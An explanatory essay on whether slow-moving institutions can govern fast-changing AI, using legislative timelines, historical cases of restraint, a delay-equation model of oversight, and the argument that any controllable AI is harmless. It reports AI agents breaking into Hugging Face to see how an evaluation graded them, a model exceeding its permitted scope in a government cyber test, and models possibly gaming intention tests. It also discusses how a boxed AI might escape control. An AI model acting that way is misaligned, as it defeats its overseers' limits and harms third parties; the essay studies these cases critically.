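# When slower institutions can constrain a faster-moving technology

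## What it means for a slow institution to constrain a fast technology

Governments usually control dangerous technologies through laws, agencies and treaties that take years to set up, but some technologies change within months. Lawyers have worried about this mismatch since the railways, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more pressing. The leading companies now release new models every few weeks, while the European Union needed more than three years to pass its main law on AI. Some people conclude that any AI a bureaucracy could control must be too weak to threaten anyone. Others point to older cases, such as nuclear materials and ozone-depleting chemicals, in which slow institutions changed how states and companies behaved.

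An institution here means a lasting organisation or body of rules that directs how people behave, such as a parliament, a court or a treaty. A bureaucracy is an organisation of officials who work through fixed procedures and a chain of command. Bureaucracies are slow partly by design, because their procedures require officials to hear the people affected and to leave a record that a court can check. The technologies that most worry these officials are often dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful or military uses. Research on a virus can help both vaccine makers and weapon makers, so banning it outright would give up the benefit as well as the danger.

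An intervention is an effective constraint if it makes actors stop, slow down or change course when they are able and willing to continue. Passing a law counts only if the law has one of these effects. A delay is enough, even if the actors eventually reach their goal.

An institution can apply a constraint in two different places. System control means directing or stopping a technology while it is operating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "control" in roughly this sense, to mean the ability to adjust or halt a system that acts in unwanted ways. Upstream control means acting on the people, firms, money or materials needed to make or release the technology. A customs officer who seizes parts for a uranium centrifuge exercises upstream control without needing to know how to run the centrifuge.

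An AI model is a program whose behavior is determined by numbers learned from data, called parameters or weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it after release, which matters a great deal to an institution that expects to act late. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Some laws use it to decide which models carry extra duties.

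### Three delays

The speed gap is the difference between how fast a technology changes and how fast an institution can notice, decide and enforce. Noticing takes time because officials have to find out that a capability exists and that it matters. Deciding takes time because they have to agree on a response, which for a law means drafting, bargaining and voting. Enforcing takes time because an agency has to hire staff and firms may have a grace period before they must change their behavior. A remedy for one delay may not shorten another. For example, requiring companies to report what they build helps officials notice sooner, but a parliament can still deadlock over how to respond.

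Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the gap somewhat differently. Embodied AI is AI with a physical body, such as a warehouse robot. Liu's "observational lag" is the time until the spread of these machines and their effects on work become reliably visible. "Institutional lag" is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response, and "distributive lag" is the time between measurable damage to wages or employment and help reaching the affected workers. Observational and institutional lag correspond fairly well to noticing and deciding. Distributive lag is about compensation, though, and Liu has no separate stage for enforcement, which matters most when the aim is to stop somebody.

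Liu treats a delay as over only when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers funded or material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also considers coverage, since a regulator can react quickly to everything it sees and still see only a small share of what is going on. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure does not show which tasks the robots took over. Employment statistics also miss changes in tasks, because a warehouse worker who used to carry and pick, and now only picks, is still counted as employed.

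### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law and regulation to lag behind technical change. The usual explanation is that technical change speeds up because inventions build on one another, while legislatures deadlock, agencies pile procedure on procedure, and courts can take years over a single case. Adam Thierer, a policy writer sceptical of regulation, illustrates the speed of technical change in The Bridge (2018) with the price of sequencing a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in about two decades. When law lags, some new activities fall under rules written for older machines, and others fall under no useful rules.

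David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known, because industries and habits have grown up around it. Faster lawmaking would not remove the dilemma, because in the early years a parliament would still not know what to legislate about.

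Bengio and colleagues describe much the same bind for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to those risks. In the same report, they also describe the pacing problem, noting that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

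### How long rules take, and how long models last

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the law's passage, national governments agreed on their common position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the final votes followed in spring 2024. The technology the law had to cover changed during this process. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal, and Parliament's 2023 position included a layered scheme for the kind of general-purpose model behind it. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), and its rules on general-purpose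 models were due to apply a year later.

Enforcement of other parts has been delayed much further. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to the Council's announcement on *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The rules for AI inside other products will therefore apply more than seven years after they were proposed.

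The amendment moved quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and political agreement came in May 2026, five months later by the count in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it entered into force, six days before the old deadline. Postponing duties is probably easier than creating them, but the amendment also added a ban on AI systems that generate nude images of real people. Institutions seem to be slow partly because of disagreement and the lack of a deadline, which vary from case to case. Governments can act even faster when they need no new statute. Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the United States put Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, under export controls three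 days after its release.

Treaties are at the other extreme. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and lets inspectors check that states comply. Estimates of how long it took to negotiate depend on the starting date. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, gives 12 years of negotiation before the text of September 1992. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2022), gives about twenty, counting from the signing of the biological weapons treaty in 1972. A chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS, shows that chemical weapons were on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference in August 1968 but got a dedicated working group only in March 1980. After the signing in January 1993, states took four more years to prepare the organisation that would carry out the inspections.

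| Measure | Proposed, or first on the agenda | Text agreed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months |
| Amendment to the AI Act | November 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | August 1968 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 28 years 8 months |

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted the flagship models that companies released between 1 January and 22 September 2026. Anthropic released eight and OpenAI six, or one every 19 days between them, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more in the same period, so a new flagship appeared about every six days. At their 2026 rate, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would release roughly sixty models in the time the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force.

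Users move almost as fast. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. In those data, a model in use had a half-life of six weeks, and most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. If a regulator spent two months examining a model, customers like these would have moved on to another by about the time it finished. Vercel's customers are largely software developers, and a hospital or a bank probably switches more slowly.

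Release counts exaggerate the gap somewhat. Many releases are cheaper or slightly better versions of the last one, and the two OpenAI added on 22 September were notable partly for halving the price. A rule goes out of date only when models can do something it does not provide for, or when what it measures no longer tracks the danger. That happens less often than every 19 days, though nobody has a good figure for how often.

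### Does the law need to catch up at all?

Some lawyers think it is misleading to picture law and technology as being in a race. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that most new technology does not require the law to catch up, because all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Where the law is unclear, courts still have to decide, since a judge cannot refuse a case because the machine in it is new. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex was complete. The rules for telephone and post differed, and a telex was instant like a call but written like a letter. The court applied the telephone rule without needing new legislation.

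In a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) objects that the race metaphor treats "law" and "technology" as two things at measurable stages of progress. She replaces it with four more specific problems. A new practice may need a special law. It may be unclear how existing rules apply to it. Existing rules may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may rest on a fact that is no longer true. For example, the old doctrine that a landowner owns all the air above a field made sense until balloons were invented. Only the need for a special law fits the picture of a legislature lagging behind an inventor, and many inventions, such as the electric can opener she cites, raise none of the four problems.

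*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a more combative version of the argument. It says that new technologies have historically provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting statutes are brittle and protect established firms, when the general tools of the common law would have been enough. Thierer, in The Bridge, thinks it is mostly right to see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit". His example is the US government's attempt in the late 1990s to break up Microsoft, which he says the market made pointless when the Firefox and Chrome browsers arrived. But Microsoft and the government settled in 2001, before either browser existed, so the case may have made room for them.

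The objection refutes the claim that new technology operates in a legal vacuum, but it is weaker against the speed gap, because a law can cover a technology without constraining anyone who works on it. Courts act when somebody brings a case, generally after the harm, and Bennett Moses herself calls the process slow and piecemeal. With AI it may also be hard to know whom to sue. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and the businesses that deploy the applications. And if a weapon kills thousands, no one could compensate for the harm afterwards, so it helps little that murder was already illegal.

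### How to tell whether governance worked

If coverage is not enough to show that an institution succeeded, we need to ask what actors who were able and willing to continue would have done without the intervention. The fate of the technology is weaker evidence, because inventors and governments often drop technologies that don't work or that nobody wants. States would comply with a treaty against a useless weapon even if the treaty had no effect on their behavior. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the intervention, so historians have to infer it from what the actors did before the rule, how much they had already spent, and what similar actors beyond its reach went on doing.

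The research group AI Impacts uses a similar filter. Its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes a technology only if somebody appears to have had strong reasons to develop it and held back anyway. Within it is a shorter list of cases where concern about harm to other people outweighed the incentive. This shorter list includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, with an estimated value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

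Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, compiled the largest collection and described it in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal blog Verfassungsblog. He counted about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and said that many needed much more analysis. The cases vary widely. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

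Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than machines that nobody built. When a state turns down a promising technology, observers tend to assume afterwards that it could never have worked. This is a fair warning against pessimism, but the lack of records about unbuilt technologies also makes it hard to show that a given case was restraint at all.

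Critics of the catalogue argue that some entries have more mundane explanations in engineering and cost, and their main example is the electric car. It held an equal share of the US market in the 1900s, and the Verfassungsblog essay attributes its decline to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. The critics think it much more likely that batteries were too weak until lithium-ion cells arrived. The reply in Maas's defence is that the causes are connected: electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand crank, and a public that cared more about clean air might have paid for better batteries sooner. Even if that is right, the electric car isn't a case of governance, because no institution was trying to stop it.

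The counterfactual test shortens the list considerably. The flying shuttle, a weaving device that came five thousand years after weaving, fails because apparently nobody had thought of it, so nobody was able to proceed. Nuclear-powered aircraft are doubtful because cost counted against them as well as risk. The sawmills pass in an odd way, since investors who were able to proceed held back because of a law that did not exist. Weather control is a stronger case because a state that had already run such programmes was plainly able to continue and had been willing. Maas concedes much of this and says that only a few cases of restraint seem to have come from real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

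He also doubts that the cases carry over easily to AI. Unilateral restraint was more common where a technology took a long time to develop and gave its developers nothing to sell along the way, where one institution owned the whole effort, or where the public disliked the idea. AI companies sell every intermediate version, and several of them compete.

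## The argument that any AI a bureaucracy could control is harmless

Maas's doubts about AI concern the companies that build it, but a more radical doubt concerns the technology itself. Centrifuges and refrigerants do not react to the officials who regulate them, but a capable enough AI might work out what the officials were planning and act before they did. In that case, we could learn very little about controlling AI from the record of older technologies.

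In its short form, the argument is that any AI a bureaucracy could control is too weak to threaten anyone, so governance works only where nobody needs it. This wording is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to it make longer arguments, and some of them would reject the conclusion. It rests on three premises:

1. An AI is a threat only if it outthinks or outpaces the institutions responsible for it.
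2. An institution cannot control anything that outthinks or outpaces it.
3. Governing AI means that institutions control AI systems.

The conclusion follows from these premises, which is easiest to see by working backwards. An institution that can govern an AI can control it. If it can control the AI, the AI does not outmatch the institution, and an AI that does not outmatch the institution is no threat. So anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

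### Where the argument comes from

The oldest source is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA symposium. The "singularity" is the point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technical progress and our ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030 and did not think governments could prevent it, even if all of them understood the danger and were terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

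Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine such a machine and examine its output before using it. In reply, Vinge imagined a person locked in a house with a thin data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give the masters that happened to set the prisoner free. One of the prisoner's years lasts about 32 seconds outside, so the masters would have only minutes to detect the trick. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, which competitors would then build.

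Vinge's point about rules is the closest precursor to the short argument, but he claims that a safe machine would be weaker than its rivals, not that it would be harmless. His claim about laws depends on competition rather than speed, and its record is mixed. The first atomic bomb came out of a race, as Vinge would predict, but states later gave up most of their nuclear weapons programmes, so they sometimes show restraint even when a technology offers a large military advantage. Vinge also left some room for choice, since he thought people could still set the "initial conditions" of the change.

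Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares humanity to the chief executive of a fast-growing company who experiences one day for every fifty that the staff work. The executive sees only a tiny summary of what happened, and the executive's instructions address a situation the staff left behind weeks ago. At that ratio, the time the EU took to pass the AI Act would be about 167 years for an AI.

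Aguirre sets a demanding standard for control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are, even if it meant well, because it would think too fast and in too complicated a way for their decisions to matter much. If it did not mean well, they would be competing against a faster and better strategist. Companies and states racing each other would be under pressure to hand over decisions anyway. Aguirre does not call control impossible in principle. Engineers might achieve it by proving mathematically that a system is safe and then adding capability gradually, but he thinks companies would have to reverse their current approach almost completely.

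The analogy represents the difference in speed fairly, but it exaggerates the executive's isolation. In a firm of 50,000 people, the staff do 50,000 hours of work for every hour the chief executive does. Executives cope because auditors, managers and colleagues work at the same speed as the people they watch. The analogy leaves open whether people could delegate the same oversight to trustworthy machines.

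Scott Veitch, a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Veitch starts with companies that copy text from the internet to train their models. The companies and copyright holders disagree about whether this is legal, but both accept that the law applies. By contrast, an autonomous AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a task over many steps without asking a person each time, is not a legal person, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. Veitch calls the result "a-legality", behavior that the law can classify as neither legal nor illegal. Veitch thinks authoritarian governments are in no better position than democratic ones, because they too are building these systems into their basic functions.

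Veitch writes that applying modern law to such an agent would be like reading a criminal statute to a horse. But the comparison undermines the conclusion, because legislatures have long regulated horses by putting duties on their owners and riders. A machine's lack of fear of prison matters only when no person or company is responsible for it. Veitch's best example is therefore the agent that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, and manages its own money and computing power. Veitch also points out that the AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses. That exemption is a serious gap, but governments chose it, so it is weak evidence about whether they could regulate those uses.

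### Does a threat have to be clever?

A virus or a nerve agent such as sarin can kill a lot of people without outthinking a health ministry. So "threat" in the first premise can't mean everything that might cause mass deaths.

AI can be dangerous in the same way if a person supplies the intention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had found concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biological work, and that it had blocked what may have been attempts to misuse them for weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply in full. A model can help with a weapons project without being cleverer than the state, as long as it has knowledge its user lacks.

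A defender of the argument could answer that these dangers come from people, whom the police can arrest, and that the argument was always about AI acting on its own. That is a reasonable way to narrow the premise, but it doesn't make the premise true. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). None of these systems was close to outmatching a government, and Kapoor and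 Narayanan describe the rogue agents as incompetent at hiding their tracks.

The damage was small, so a defender can narrow the claim again and say that only a catastrophe caused by AI acting alone requires a superior AI. This may be right about an AI that takes over a country, but it is less convincing about one that helps to start an epidemic, where a single success could be enough. Slower harms don't require a superior AI either. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) worries less about a rebellion than about what happens as people rebuild human work around AI.

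### Can officials direct what they do not understand?

Institutions routinely control people who know more than their own officials do, and government would be very limited if they could not. Judges decide engineering disputes after hearing engineers who disagree, and politicians with no training in physics directed the physicists who built nuclear weapons.

The obvious reply is that experts are people, who think at about the same speed as officials, need months to carry out a large plan, and usually don't want to go to prison. Other experts can check their work and may report them. A very fast AI would have the expertise without these constraints. Veitch's point about punishment is strongest here, because much of the state's power over experts comes from what it can take away from them.

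Developers have powers over a model that no state has over a physicist. They can retrain it, copy it, test it thousands of times and switch it off. But it is hard to know whether the retraining worked. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of their models' intentions, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody therefore knows how much control these powers give developers.

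Speed alone is also a poor guide to whether people can control a machine. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any official. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where some adjustments have to happen faster than a person can make them. Engineers build narrow automatic tools for those adjustments, and people keep control of the plant. A defender might rightly object that a reactor's control system has one narrow job and no strategy, but then the danger comes from the combination of speed, broad ability and conflicting aims, and the premise mentions only speed and thinking.

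No single meaning of "outmatch" makes both premises true. If it means being faster or cleverer at something, the second premise is false, because people control calculators and politicians direct physicists. If it means being able to win a contest with the institution for control, the second premise is true almost by definition. But the first premise then means that nothing is a threat unless it could beat the state, which viruses and nerve agents disprove.

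### Acting before there is anything to control

The third premise equates governance with controlling AI systems themselves, but governments could in principle also restrict the inputs to AI, much as customs officers seize centrifuge parts.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction but also hold that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe. These beliefs are consistent if the policy applies before anyone has built superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and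 countries. The United States did not have to outthink an Anthropic model to put it under export controls in June 2026, because it gave the order to a company.

Upstream control has two limits, though. It has to come before the dangerous system exists or, for an open-weight model, before release. It also works only while the makers still need something from outside, such as chips, electricity, money or skilled staff. A company that already owns enough chips depends less each year on outsiders who might refuse it. If AI systems take over most AI research, the company will also need fewer employees, so fewer people could object or tell a regulator. The kind of agent Veitch worries about, with its own money and rented computers, might eventually need no maker at all.

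Both limits concern timing and dependence and have little to do with intelligence. Vinge's objection about competition also applies here, because a country that restricts its own companies may only help companies in another country. Whether it does depends on who makes the inputs and whether they cooperate, which varies greatly between technologies.

### Four cases

Take four things that differ in how clever, fast and dangerous they are.

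| | Better or faster than officials? | Dangerous? | System control | Upstream control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, at arithmetic | No | Easy | Pointless |
| Nerve agent | No, it has no mind | Yes | None after release | Possible, through ingredients and factories |
| Model useful for cyberattacks | Yes, at parts of hacking | Yes, with or without a human attacker | Possible on the developer's own computers | Possible until someone releases or steals the weights |
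| Mind a million times faster than ours | Yes, at almost anything | Yes, if its aims conflict with ours | Very doubtful | Possible only before it runs |

Nerve agents are the strongest counterexample to the argument. They have no intelligence, but they are deadly and nobody can call them back once they are released. The Chemical Weapons Convention is still worthwhile because governing a technology doesn't require controlling it in operation, and the convention's bans and inspections apply before anyone releases the gas.

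The hacking model is harder to classify. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Mythos is better than nearly all officials at a dangerous task, yet Anthropic could still decide how to release it and put safeguards on it. The word "stumbled" is worrying, however, because if the builders did not expect the ability, a legislature would certainly not have written a rule for it in advance. The incidents at OpenAI and at the UK institute also show that control on the developer's own computers fails if the developer leaves a way onto the internet.

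The argument looks strong only for a very fast mind. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed would give it more than 57,000 years to think. Courts and committees would be too slow to respond. Even so, the people who decide whether to switch the machine on think at ordinary speed, and an institution can constrain them.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that an institution cannot count on stopping an AI that is already running if the AI works against it, acts much faster than it can notice, decide and enforce, and no longer depends on anything it could withhold. Any effective constraint on such an AI has to come earlier. This is much less comfortable than it may sound, because nobody knows in advance which model will be the first to meet these conditions. But it implies that governments should act before one does,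 whereas the short argument implies that they shouldn't bother.

### Safe because they are weak

In 2026 an outside evaluator produced some evidence in the argument's favour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defends the company's view that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. The defence is a chain of claims, beginning with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious things in secret. Later claims concern the company's safeguards, which it considers "likely" to limit a catastrophe from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to limit one from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

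METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training in good behavior. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says nothing was removed and no conclusion changed.

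This is partly what the argument predicts. The models were safe mainly because they were weak, and only secondarily because anyone controlled them. If capabilities keep growing, that protection will shrink whether or not the safeguards improve. It was already shrinking in the summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports. Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access for a second assessment, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

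This evidence only partly supports the argument. METR was judging one company's safeguards at one time, and a government has other means, such as refusing permission to train the next model. "Limited" here means too limited to cause a catastrophe by working against the developer, and a model that is limited in this sense can still do harm. The same company's models could do serious hacking, and one had gone outside its limits in a government test a few weeks earlier. So an AI can be too weak to escape its makers and still dangerous enough to need governing. The short argument overlooks this combination, which seems to be roughly where frontier models were in the summer of 2026.

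### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject more of the argument than anyone else discussed here. They think the thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. In their view, people get most of their power from tools, which is why modern humans are vastly more powerful than their distant ancestors despite being biologically similar. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who work with the help of AI.

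Narayanan and Kapoor then split the feared chain of events into two steps. Growing capability might give AI systems power, and that power might lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they focus on giving the powerful system good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but want people and organisations to withhold the power. On this view, the second premise fails because a system can be extremely capable and still have no authority to move money or run a factory.

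They also expect the speed gap to matter less than the pace of model releases suggests. They argue in the essay that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which is slow. Factories took nearly forty years to get much out of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly each version could learn on real roads. If AI changes society at a similar pace, a law that takes three years to pass may be fast enough.

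Events in 2026 damaged part of this case, as Kapoor and Narayanan have acknowledged. They now write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, before a model is widely used. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These concessions are important because the time factories take to redesign themselves gives no protection against a danger that appears in a company's own tests. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that another of their predictions held up, because agents misbehaved visibly and caused a public outcry while they were still far from doing serious harm. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that with enough investment control could keep pace with capability. They want policymakers to make clear that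 companies are liable for what their agents do, which is also the simplest answer to Veitch's horse.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explain why they think the debate so often misses institutions. They chart how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously people take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI company leaders take that potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to sweep them away. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that view, so they concentrate on slowing capabilities. Others defend existing institutions as if they must never change. The three authors take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They call institutions a source of stability in a turbulent time but say they need serious reform.

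Kapoor and colleagues mainly recommend that societies become more resilient, because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. This recommendation weakens the third premise in a way that upstream control does not. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from an AI attacker, whoever controls the AI. Resilience therefore lets governments reduce a danger without controlling AI systems or their inputs, though it is not a substitute for an effective constraint because it does not constrain the attacker.

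None of this refutes the narrower claim about a fast and hostile system that depends on nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, and they do not try to predict it. They mostly deny that thinking fast means acting fast. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait for a chemical reaction to finish or for concrete to set. But Vinge's prisoner needs only to talk, and a hacking agent needs only a network connection. The outside world causes the least delay in those two areas, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that AI improved faster than they had expected in one of them.

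### Where the equation is too strict

Engineers can avoid the bound by forecasting. The overseer predicts what x will be when the correction arrives and responds to that prediction instead of to an old measurement. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) shows that, for a linear system whose behaviour is known, some feedback of this kind works however long the delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues extend the method to systems whose behaviour changes over time and whose present state the overseer must estimate from only a few sensors.

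But errors in the forecast growth rate compound over the delay. If the doubling time is 4 months and the delay is 40 months, the forecaster multiplies the current figure by 1,024. If growth turns out 10% faster than forecast, the true factor is 2,048, and if it turns out 1.9 times as fast, the factor is more than half a million. A forecast can therefore give a legislature some extra months, but probably not several years.

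Setting a limit in advance avoids the problem more completely. A parliament does not have to meet each time a car speeds, because it has already set the speed limit and the police only have to apply it. Taking years to write such a rule does no harm if the rule is ready before anyone reaches the limit. After that, the only delay that matters is the time it takes to detect a breach and respond.

The equation also treats capability and harm as the same thing, but harm may grow more slowly. If harm grows as the fourth root of capability, a 4-month doubling time for capability becomes a 16-month doubling time for harm, and the overseer can tolerate a delay of 23 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives some reason to think that ordinary use lags behind capability in this way. At 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI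 measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

Those figures cover useful work in messy surroundings, but some harms grow differently. For some tasks even a low success rate matters a great deal, because a person can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a small gain in capability can cause a large increase in harm. A government might reasonably accept a two-year delay in responding to changes in office work, but almost no delay in responding to help with a biological weapon.

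## How much delay an overseer can afford

Whether three years is too long for a law depends on how fast the technology it regulates is changing. Engineers who design automatic controls, such as autopilots, can answer a simplified version of this question exactly, and their answer gives a rough idea of how late an institution can act.

Suppose x is the amount by which some danger exceeds the level people are willing to accept. Left alone, x grows at a rate a, like a debt with compound interest. An overseer pushes it back in proportion to its size, which engineers call proportional feedback, and k is the strength of the push. If the overseer acted instantly, any k larger than a would bring x down to zero. But an institution needs time to notice, decide and enforce, so it responds to the x of d months ago:

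dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d)

When the delay is long, a weak push fails because it responds to an older, smaller x and can't keep up with its growth. A strong push fails because the overseer keeps pushing hard after x has fallen, driving it far below zero. For a law, that would mean forbidding things that people would have accepted. The overseer then relaxes too late, and x swings back further than before.

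Control breaks down at the borderline where x swings forever without growing or shrinking, like cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives a = k·cos(ωd) and ω = k·sin(ωd), which together give a·d = ωd/tan(ωd). At the first such borderline, ωd lies between zero and a right angle, where the right-hand side is always less than 1. So control has failed by the time a·d reaches 1, whatever the value of k.

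Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove this bound in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, a paper on the kind of equations that describe heat and chemical reactions. They also show that the exact limit for a given k is arccos(a/k)/√(k²−a²). This limit is close to 1/a when k is barely larger than a, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows. These results can only serve as an illustration for policy, because nobody has measured k for an institution such as a parliament.

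A quantity that grows at rate a doubles every 0.693/a months, so the upper limit on the delay, 1/a, is about 1.44 doubling times. If something doubles every 4 months, the overseer has at most about 5.8 months to notice, decide and enforce. That limit applies only to the weakest correction that works. If the strength of the correction, k, is twice the growth rate, the limit falls to 3.5 months, and at five times the growth rate it falls to 1.6 months. A government that acts late will be tempted to compensate with harsh measures, but these reduce the delay it can have without losing control.

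The same arithmetic gives the fastest growth that each of the processes timed earlier could keep up with.

| Process | Time from proposal or first agenda to entry into force | Shortest doubling time it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the EU AI Act | 8 months | 5.5 months |
| EU AI Act | 40 months | 28 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 344 months | About 20 years |

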